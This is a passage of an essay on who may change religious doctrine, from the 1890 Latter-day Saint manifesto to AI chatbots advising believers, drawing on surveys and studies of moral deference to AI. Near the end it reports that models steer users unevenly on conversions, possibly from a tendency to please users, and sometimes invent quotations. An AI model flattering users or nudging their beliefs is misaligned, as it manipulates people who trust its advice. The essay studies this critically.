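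Wilford Woodruff, Taylor's successor, had already forbidden new plural marriages in the church's main ceremonial building in Salt Lake City, but had not told the public. Colleagues begged him to announce the ban so that the church would get at least some credit, but he waited. On 25 September 1890 he wrote in his journal that he was "under the necessity of acting for the temporal salvation of the church", and that he had prayed and felt inspired. In his manifesto he promised to obey the law and advised members to do the same, but did not mention a revelation. On 6 October a church conference voted to accept the manifesto as "authoritative and binding".

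Some members said that Woodruff had simply given in, and he answered them in talks in the autumn of 1891. He said God had told him to ask them whether it was wiser to keep up plural marriage and lose the temples, the rites performed there for the living and the dead, and their leaders' freedom, or to stop and keep all these. He added that the losses would end plural marriage in any case. The 1887 law exempted buildings used only for worship, but Woodruff evidently did not expect this to save the temples. He also said that without a command from God he would have let the temples go and gone to prison himself.

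Woodruff's question presented a choice between two sacred things, plural marriage and the temples. Tetlock found that people tolerate this kind of trade much better than trading something sacred for money. The question also removed much of the dilemma, because if plural marriage was lost either way, members were only deciding whether to lose the temples too.

The church followed every step its own rules required. The president acted, his counsellors and the apostles agreed, and the members voted. The manifesto would therefore pass a test based only on who made the decision. Yet the government had put the church in a position where refusal meant ruin, and a threat of prison gives people a reason to stop without giving them any reason to think that their marriages are wrong.

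Aristotle discusses a similar case, in which a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would choose to do so in fair weather, but the decision is still the captain's, and a sensible one. In the same way, the 1890 manifesto seems to have been a legitimate decision of the church, even though Congress was wrong to force it. The threats changed the church's practice, as Woodruff committed members to obeying the law of the land. But he did not say that plural marriage had been a mistake, and the revelation to Smith remains in the church's scriptures.

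The church took longer to accept the change. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Manifesto* calls the end of plural marriage "a process rather than a single event". According to Doctrine and Covenants Central's *Commentary on OD 1*, many members struggled to accept Woodruff's decision, and his wording left it unclear whether new plural marriages could continue in places like Mexico, where some did. In 1904 Joseph F. Smith, then president, prohibited them everywhere and threatened to excommunicate anyone who performed one. Two apostles who had performed such marriages resigned the following year.

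In contract law, a person who signs under duress can confirm the agreement later, once the threat has gone. Smith's 1904 statement is a doubtful confirmation, because a Senate committee was then questioning him about polygamy. But no one has threatened to seize the church's property for a very long time, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* reports that lawyers now consider the 1887 act unconstitutional. The church still forbids plural marriage, and its present members accept the change freely, even if their great-grandparents did not. Some of those who never accepted it formed separate groups that still practise plural marriage.

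### Outsiders argue, insiders decide

These objections suggest a middle position, in which anyone may offer evidence and reasons, but the people the tradition recognises as entitled to decide should make the decision. Mill's missionaries, An-Na'im's dialogue, Isaac's audience with the pope and Heschel's memorandum all fit this position. It also explains why Congress was wrong in 1887 to stop arguing with the Latter-day Saints and begin confiscating their property.

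It is probably the best general rule available, and it keeps what is right in the self-government argument without requiring anyone to ignore a good reason. But it leaves several hard questions open.

The principle that insiders should decide doesn't settle which insiders. Lowry Nelson and Lester Bush were lifelong Latter-day Saints, but they could only offer reasons, as an outsider could. In most churches, nearly all members can argue for a change but have no part in deciding on it. Women have no vote in a Catholic council or among the Latter-day Saint apostles. Insiders disagree about whether that is proper, and the principle leaves the question to the people whose authority is in dispute.

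It can also be hard to tell a reason from pressure. Stanford ended athletic relations with Brigham Young University over the restriction. It was free to choose its opponents, but its decision also put pressure on the church. The church could withstand that pressure, and its leaders reaffirmed the restriction in 1969. Their predecessors had withstood much heavier pressure over plural marriage, including prison, for nearly thirty years before they gave way. Pressure becomes coercion at some point between cancelling a game and confiscating a church's treasury, but the rule leaves that point undefined.

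The rule also sets no deadline. If the people entitled to decide keep rejecting good reasons for change, the people wronged by the teaching have to wait, and outsiders may only repeat their arguments. Most people would let the state step in when a teaching leads to violence or child abuse, as Walzer's minimal code would. Fewer would let it step in because a church refuses to ordain someone. Other cases fall in between, such as that of an adult who accepts serious harm because she has never heard that she could refuse it.

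Finally, religious authorities cannot decide questions of fact. A council can settle what Catholics are to teach about the crucifixion, but its vote could not make first-century Jews guilty or innocent. Likewise, a church president can end a restriction but cannot decide who began it. An insider's authority adds nothing to the evidence on such questions, and a careful outsider may be in a better position to say what happened.

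## What follows for AI systems that advise believers?

Many believers now take questions about their faith to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots can quote Paul, Aquinas and the Talmud in one reply, but they are outsiders because they belong to no religion. If outsiders may offer reasons but only insiders should decide, a chatbot may explain a doctrine and argue about it but should not settle it. That rule works well enough for human critics but is harder to apply to a machine that talks privately to millions of people.

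### How believers use chatbots

Barna, a firm that surveys American Christians, polled 1,514 US adults in November 2025, and 30% agreed at least somewhat that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor, according to Christianity Daily. The figure was 34% among practising Christians, 27% among non-Christians and about 40% among millennials and Generation Z. The question is a poor measure of trust, since someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots could agree.

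In Barna research reported in Baptist Standard's *Barna research suggests more Christians are adopting AI*, 22 to 25% of practising Christians used AI for questions of faith, compared with 38 to 66% for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. According to 99.5 The Word's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*, 73% of respondents worried about people losing their religion because of AI.

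People who are more religious seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults in two rounds during 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). They combined how often people prayed and attended services into one score, and compared it with how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation was modest, at 0.31 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, and remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics.

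A general habit of seeking moral advice accounted for most of the link between prayer and consulting chatbots, since people who prayed more also consulted more non-religious sources. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority accounted for a smaller part. Surveys like these can't establish causation, and some of the correlation would arise because some people tend to pick high answers on any scale. If the explanation is right, though, a believer usually treats a chatbot as one adviser among several, which should reassure the clergy a little.

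Zheng and colleagues add that millions of people use chatbots designed as spiritual guides or even as deities, and that some people use them to confess. Believers don't accept every such product. In 2024 the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", a status that only the church can confer. After a public backlash, its owners withdrew the title within two days.

### What religious bodies say

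The Vatican has warned mainly against giving AI too high a place. In *Antiqua et nova*, its January 2025 note on AI, it cautioned against putting something humans have made in the place of God, as Zheng and colleagues summarise it. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned against relying on AI as an oracle. His first encyclical, a formal papal letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed on 25 May 2026. According to Brockhaus (2026), he warns in it of a "culture of power" that AI and the wider digital revolution are feeding. He also calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" in the encyclical. A Catholic who asks a chatbot whether to stay in the church may be treating it as an oracle, though one who asks what the catechism says about usury hardly is.

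No office could issue a rule of this kind for all Jews or all Muslims, so individual scholars will probably answer the question one at a time. In an early example from April 2026, Rabbi Mois Navon published a Jewish ethical critique of the rules that the AI company Anthropic had written for its chatbot Claude, after the company asked for feedback (Navon (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*). He offered it as criticism, not as a ruling.

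Latter-day Saints believe that new instructions for the whole church come through its president, so in their view no chatbot could start or end a doctrine, however good its arguments. Brigham Young University, which the church owns, is helping to test how AI models handle religion as part of a consortium of universities that includes Baylor, a Baptist university.

### What developers tell their models

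*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the formal framework for how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. In a summary of the document, OpenAI says that its models should be objective by default and avoid steering users with an agenda. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". OpenAI does not want its models to be neutral about everything, however. For example, it wants them to answer "Do Black lives matter?" with an unequivocal yes.

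OpenAI also lets users and the businesses that build on its models override most of these guidelines. This seems to allow a diocese to offer a chatbot that argues only for Catholic teaching, or an atheist group to offer one that argues against it. Either would be acceptable if users knew who had set it up and why.

Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, that it wants the model to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's hope that people "across ethical traditions" would recognise Claude's conduct as sensible and open-minded. Lawfare reports that the company asks Claude for "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, presenting balanced perspectives without advocating one.

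Lawfare also points out that the constitution's values, such as privacy and personal autonomy, are those of Western liberalism. A believer may notice this more than other users. If someone who considers obedience to her church a virtue asks Claude about a teaching she finds hard, she might get a balanced list of views and still feel that the reply assumed the choice was hers alone.

Two of the fifteen outside reviewers thanked in the constitution are Catholic clergy (Willison, 2026). They are Bishop Paul Tighe and a parish priest in California. Like Rabbi Abraham Heschel at the Second Vatican Council, they could offer arguments but had no vote.

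### How chatbots respond to a change of faith

The university consortium published three studies in 2026. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that general chatbots often left religion out when people asked about matters such as grief, guilt and marriage. The chatbots also steered people who were thinking of converting towards some religions and away from others.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for anyone who wants chatbots to treat religions evenly. The researchers sent 20 AI models a short message from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tested every possible switch among 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which made 182 switches and 3,640 replies. Another model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging)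 to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people scored a sample of 28 replies, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's.

Every model responded more warmly to some changes of religion than to the same changes in reverse. On average, the replies favoured joining over leaving most for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least for the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds of a model encouraging someone to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses were 58% higher than for Catholicism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Witnesses of "serious documented problems", while Llama 4 Maverick suggested prayer and scripture to a Catholic drawn to agnosticism.

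Some of this unevenness may be reasonable. Religions have different requirements for their members, and some don't seek converts, so a thoughtful friend would not respond to every change the same way. The disagreement between models is harder to defend. GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it. The facts about Buddhism are the same for every company, so Israelsen and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how each company shapes its model after the initial training on text. A person wondering about Buddhism would get encouragement or discouragement depending on which app she opened.

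Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the others tended to encourage it. The researchers say that either stance is defensible if a model applies it consistently. They tested only a single exchange and did not measure what real users did next. Companies also replace their models often, so these preferences may not last.

### Do people follow moral advice from AI?

People say they trust a machine less than a person on moral questions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas such as whether to redirect poisonous gas so that it would kill one person instead of several. They then read advice for or against the sacrifice, with the same reasons whether the adviser was described as a human expert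 or an AI.

Participants trusted the AI less than a human adviser, were less willing to take its advice on other matters and would have blamed someone more for following it. Even when they agreed with the advice, they were more likely to think the adviser had been lucky if it was an AI than if it was a human. They also trusted advisers who said that killing is simply wrong more than those who appealed to the greater good, even after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Tetlock's work on sacred values is consistent with these findings. A chatbot that set out the advantages and disadvantages of keeping a doctrine would probably offend many believers.

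*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI advisers but still moved their judgements towards what the AI recommended, especially when it appealed to duty.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated the reasons for this deference using everyday problems, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In their first study, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate, though an AI had written all of it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the two advisers influenced them equally.

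In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot some questions of their own, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had told half of the chatbots to be useless. For example, one recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to a user who complained about lazy teammates. Participants rated the useless chatbot very badly, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them as much as a good chatbot's. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. That figure seems to count movement in either direction, so part of it may come from people placing a slider slightly differently the second time.

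The third study compared advice given with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for the choice between one life and five. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a reply seems good enough and then defer to it.

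If a chatbot's recommendation has the same effect on a believer with or without a reason, the chatbot is influencing her by something other than the reason. This is a problem for the view that outsiders should be free to offer reasons, which is appealing because a believer can weigh a reason for herself, whoever gave it. Hornsey's experiments also showed that people usually get defensive when human outsiders criticise their group. That resistance gives them time to think, and chatbots may meet less of it.

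None of these experiments involved religion, and most people don't hold sacred beliefs about things like the price of a laptop. A Catholic with a settled view of abortion would presumably move much less than 18 points. Believers who are already unsure are probably the most open to influence, and they are also the most likely to ask for advice.

### How a chatbot differs from a human outsider

Chatbots are useful to believers because they can draw on a tradition's texts and on scholarship about them. In 1949, a Latter-day Saint who doubted that the restriction on Black members dated from the church's founding had no easy way to check. Today a member with the same doubt could ask a chatbot and learn about Elijah Abel's ordination in a few seconds. She would still need to look at the sources, because chatbots sometimes invent quotations and references.

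A chatbot also has no religious community, so it gains nothing if one faction wins, and nobody can excommunicate it for an honest answer. But it doesn't take part in the life of a believer's community either. Walzer's connected critic has to persuade people he lives among, and they can argue back, remember when he was wrong and stop listening to him. When a chatbot gives one Catholic bad advice, other Catholics usually don't find out. The conversion study also shows that a program can favour some religions without belonging to one.

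Scale and privacy make the biggest difference. Jules Isaac took his argument to one pope, and the bishops then debated it in front of the world's press. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to Zheng and colleagues. If one in a thousand asked in a given week whether their religion could change a teaching, that would be 900,000 conversations. A slight bias in the replies would reach all these people, and no bishop or rabbi would have a chance to answer it.

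The effect of AI advice would vary between religions. Catholic doctrine would not change even if a million Catholics changed their minds about it, but Jewish and Muslim rulings depend on the communities that adopt them. If chatbots routinely recommended Tantawi's fatwa on bank interest over Usmani's opinion, they could help decide which view prevailed among Muslims who save with banks, and their designers might not know it.

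A chatbot's owner is usually a company that wants customers to return, though most human critics have motives too. A customer who wants to leave her church, or to feel better about staying, may prefer a chatbot that agrees with her. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a tendency to please users may explain why models other than Anthropic's generally respond warmly to conversion. Muslims already ask whether jurists paid by Islamic banks can judge those banks fairly, and believers have similar reason to ask who pays for a chatbot.

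### Accommodate, challenge or help to revise?

An AI adviser could accommodate a believer's sacred value by taking it as given and helping her live by it. It could challenge the value by arguing that she should give it up. Or, if she wants to revise the value, it could help her do so by her own standards.

Accommodation respects the believer and suits most requests. Someone who asks how to keep a fast while travelling doesn't want a debate about fasting. But accommodation can't extend to matters of fact. An adviser in 1960 could have accepted that the priesthood restriction was sacred to a Latter-day Saint, but it should not have repeated the claim that Joseph Smith had declared Abel's ordination void, because the evidence was against it.

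In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that people who state a value in simple terms tend to stop noticing what those terms leave out. For example, students who chase grades may stop valuing curiosity, which grades don't measure.

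When Pope Francis revised the catechism's paragraph on the death penalty in 2018, a chatbot that took its answers only from the catechism would have changed its answer. A Catholic who asked it would have learned nothing of the long argument behind the revision, and could not have taken part in it.

The argument for challenging sacred values is that some of them do serious harm, particularly to people who have no say in them. If someone asks a chatbot to help write a sermon blaming Jews as a people for Jesus's death, the chatbot should object. Few people would call it disrespectful to point out that the Catholic Church itself rejects the charge.

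Challenging believers is much harder to defend as a general policy. The experiments suggest that people may adopt a chatbot's conclusion without being convinced by its reasons, and one company would be choosing the conclusions for many religions. The policy could also hurt reformers within those religions, whose opponents often already call them outsiders. If chatbots openly campaigned for a change, conservatives could dismiss every member who wanted it as a mouthpiece for a technology company.

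The proposal that comes closest to helping a believer revise doctrine is *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2017). It starts from Roderick Firth's older idea of an "ideal observer", an imaginary judge free of bias and passion. Their AI adviser would be just as disinterested and consistent, but would work from the user's own principles instead of a single true morality.

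An AI adviser that works from a believer's own principles can still challenge that person's views. Lowell Bennion used the Latter-day Saint belief in repentance to question the church's priesthood restriction on Black members, and an AI adviser could similarly use one of a believer's beliefs to question another. The believer would then decide which to keep.

An AI adviser also needs an accurate description of the user's principles, and people often describe their own badly. In a later proposal, Giubilini and others suggest a language model personalised to its user, so that the advice would not depend only on how well users know themselves. They admit that nobody yet knows whether it would work. Such a model would have to learn a person's values largely from what he has written and done, but religious people commonly hold ideals they fail to meet. A Catholic who has not been to Mass for a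 year may still believe he ought to go, and the model could wrongly infer that Mass no longer matters to him.

Ammann offers a way to tell good help from manipulation. She describes two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to records and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed the change himself and could have stopped at any point. Ammann thinks this is largely why his change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, whatever one thinks of jazz.

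Ammann's third case is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either, and the company profited from the viewing. Ammann counts this as a mixed case. A believer would be in much the same position if they asked a chatbot one question about confession and, after fifty friendly replies, no longer believed in it.

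A religious critic can object that Ammann's test assumes the liberal view that people should direct their own values. A monk who vows obedience hands over much of that control, and he may be very glad he did. The test probably still works in his case, since he chose the vow and can leave. It works less well for a child raised in a strict community, whose values came from others from the start. Ammann presents her account as provisional and names parenting and education as cases it has yet to address.

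Helping a believer revise her beliefs seems the best of the three positions when she has raised the question herself. When she has not, accommodation is the better default, and a chatbot should challenge her only on matters of fact or when a belief threatens serious harm to someone.

Newman's notes are easy to satisfy, and a fluent chatbot could write a respectable history of development for almost any proposed change, or for refusing it. A believer who sees only one of these histories, even one she asked for, may mistake it for her tradition's verdict.

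Developers could check for this with the method of Israelsen and colleagues, asking a model whether a church might relax a teaching, then whether it might tighten the same teaching, and comparing the warmth of the model's replies. *DeliberationBench* (2026) suggests another test. It examined whether people who discussed public policy with one of six AI models shifted their opinions in the same direction as people who had taken part in deliberative polls, in which citizens study and debate an issue together. A church could likewise compare members who discuss a teaching with a chatbot to members who study and debate it together. Catholic bishops would not accept a majority of well-informed parishioners as a guide to doctrine, but the comparison would show whether the chatbot was shifting members' opinions in ways that careful discussion among themselves would not.

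### One question, four replies

Suppose a married Catholic asks a chatbot whether her church could ever change its teaching against contraception. She hasn't said what she hopes to hear. The table summarizes four possible replies.

| Type of reply | What she would read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| History only | Popes condemned contraception in 1930 and 1968. The church did change what it taught about interest and about the guilt of the Jews. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that a change on sexuality was highly unlikely in the near future. | The choice of examples can hint at an answer |
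| Arguments on each side | Some theologians say that the ban is not infallible and that the church should learn from married couples. Others say that popes have taught it too firmly to reverse, and that it rests on the nature of marriage, which does not change. | Equal space can suggest that both sides have equal support |
| Advocacy | The church can change this teaching, and it should. | She may defer to the conclusion without weighing the reasons |
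| A ruling | You may use contraception with a clear conscience. | The chatbot has no authority to tell her this |

The historical reply is the easiest to check, and it corrects the common belief that the church never changes. But it doesn't quite answer her question, because Catholics disagree about whether usury is a good precedent for contraception. A reply that mentioned usury but left out the resurrection, a doctrine the church cannot withdraw, would bias her towards yes.

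The reply with arguments on each side shows her where the disagreement lies, but it should also indicate who holds which view. The popes have consistently supported the ban on artificial contraception, and without knowing this she could imagine an evenly divided hierarchy. The reply should also mention that most of the commission advising Paul VI favoured a change before he reaffirmed the ban in 1968, since either fact alone would mislead her.

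Advocacy would be fine if she asked for it, for instance to prepare for a debate, and if the chatbot would argue the opposite case just as well. Without a request, the chatbot would be using its influence on a question she was still thinking about. It would be equally wrong to volunteer that the teaching is beautiful and that she should trust it, though fewer developers are likely to make that mistake.

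The ruling is the worst of the four replies because it tells her what she may do, when she asked what the church might do. A Catholic could at least discover the error by asking a priest. A Muslim who received a confident ruling on bank interest might not discover it, because Muslims commonly take such questions to a scholar they trust, and the reply would look like a scholar's answer. It would be better to give him the opinions of Tantawi and Usmani, with their reasons, and remind him that the choice between them is his.

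A good answer to the Catholic would combine the first two replies, say plainly that only the pope and the bishops can change the teaching, and offer more detail on whichever part interests her. It could also ask why she wants to know. If she replies that another pregnancy would endanger her life, she needs accurate medical information straight away, and the chatbot should not withhold any of it out of respect for the doctrine. She may also want to talk to a doctor, her husband and a priest.

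If a believer asks what the chatbot itself thinks, it would decline to take a side under Anthropic's guidance on professional reticence, and probably under OpenAI's rule against an editorial stance too. She may find this evasive, since a friend would tell her. But a friend gives his opinion to one person who knows him well enough to discount it, while a chatbot answers many people who don't know it that well.
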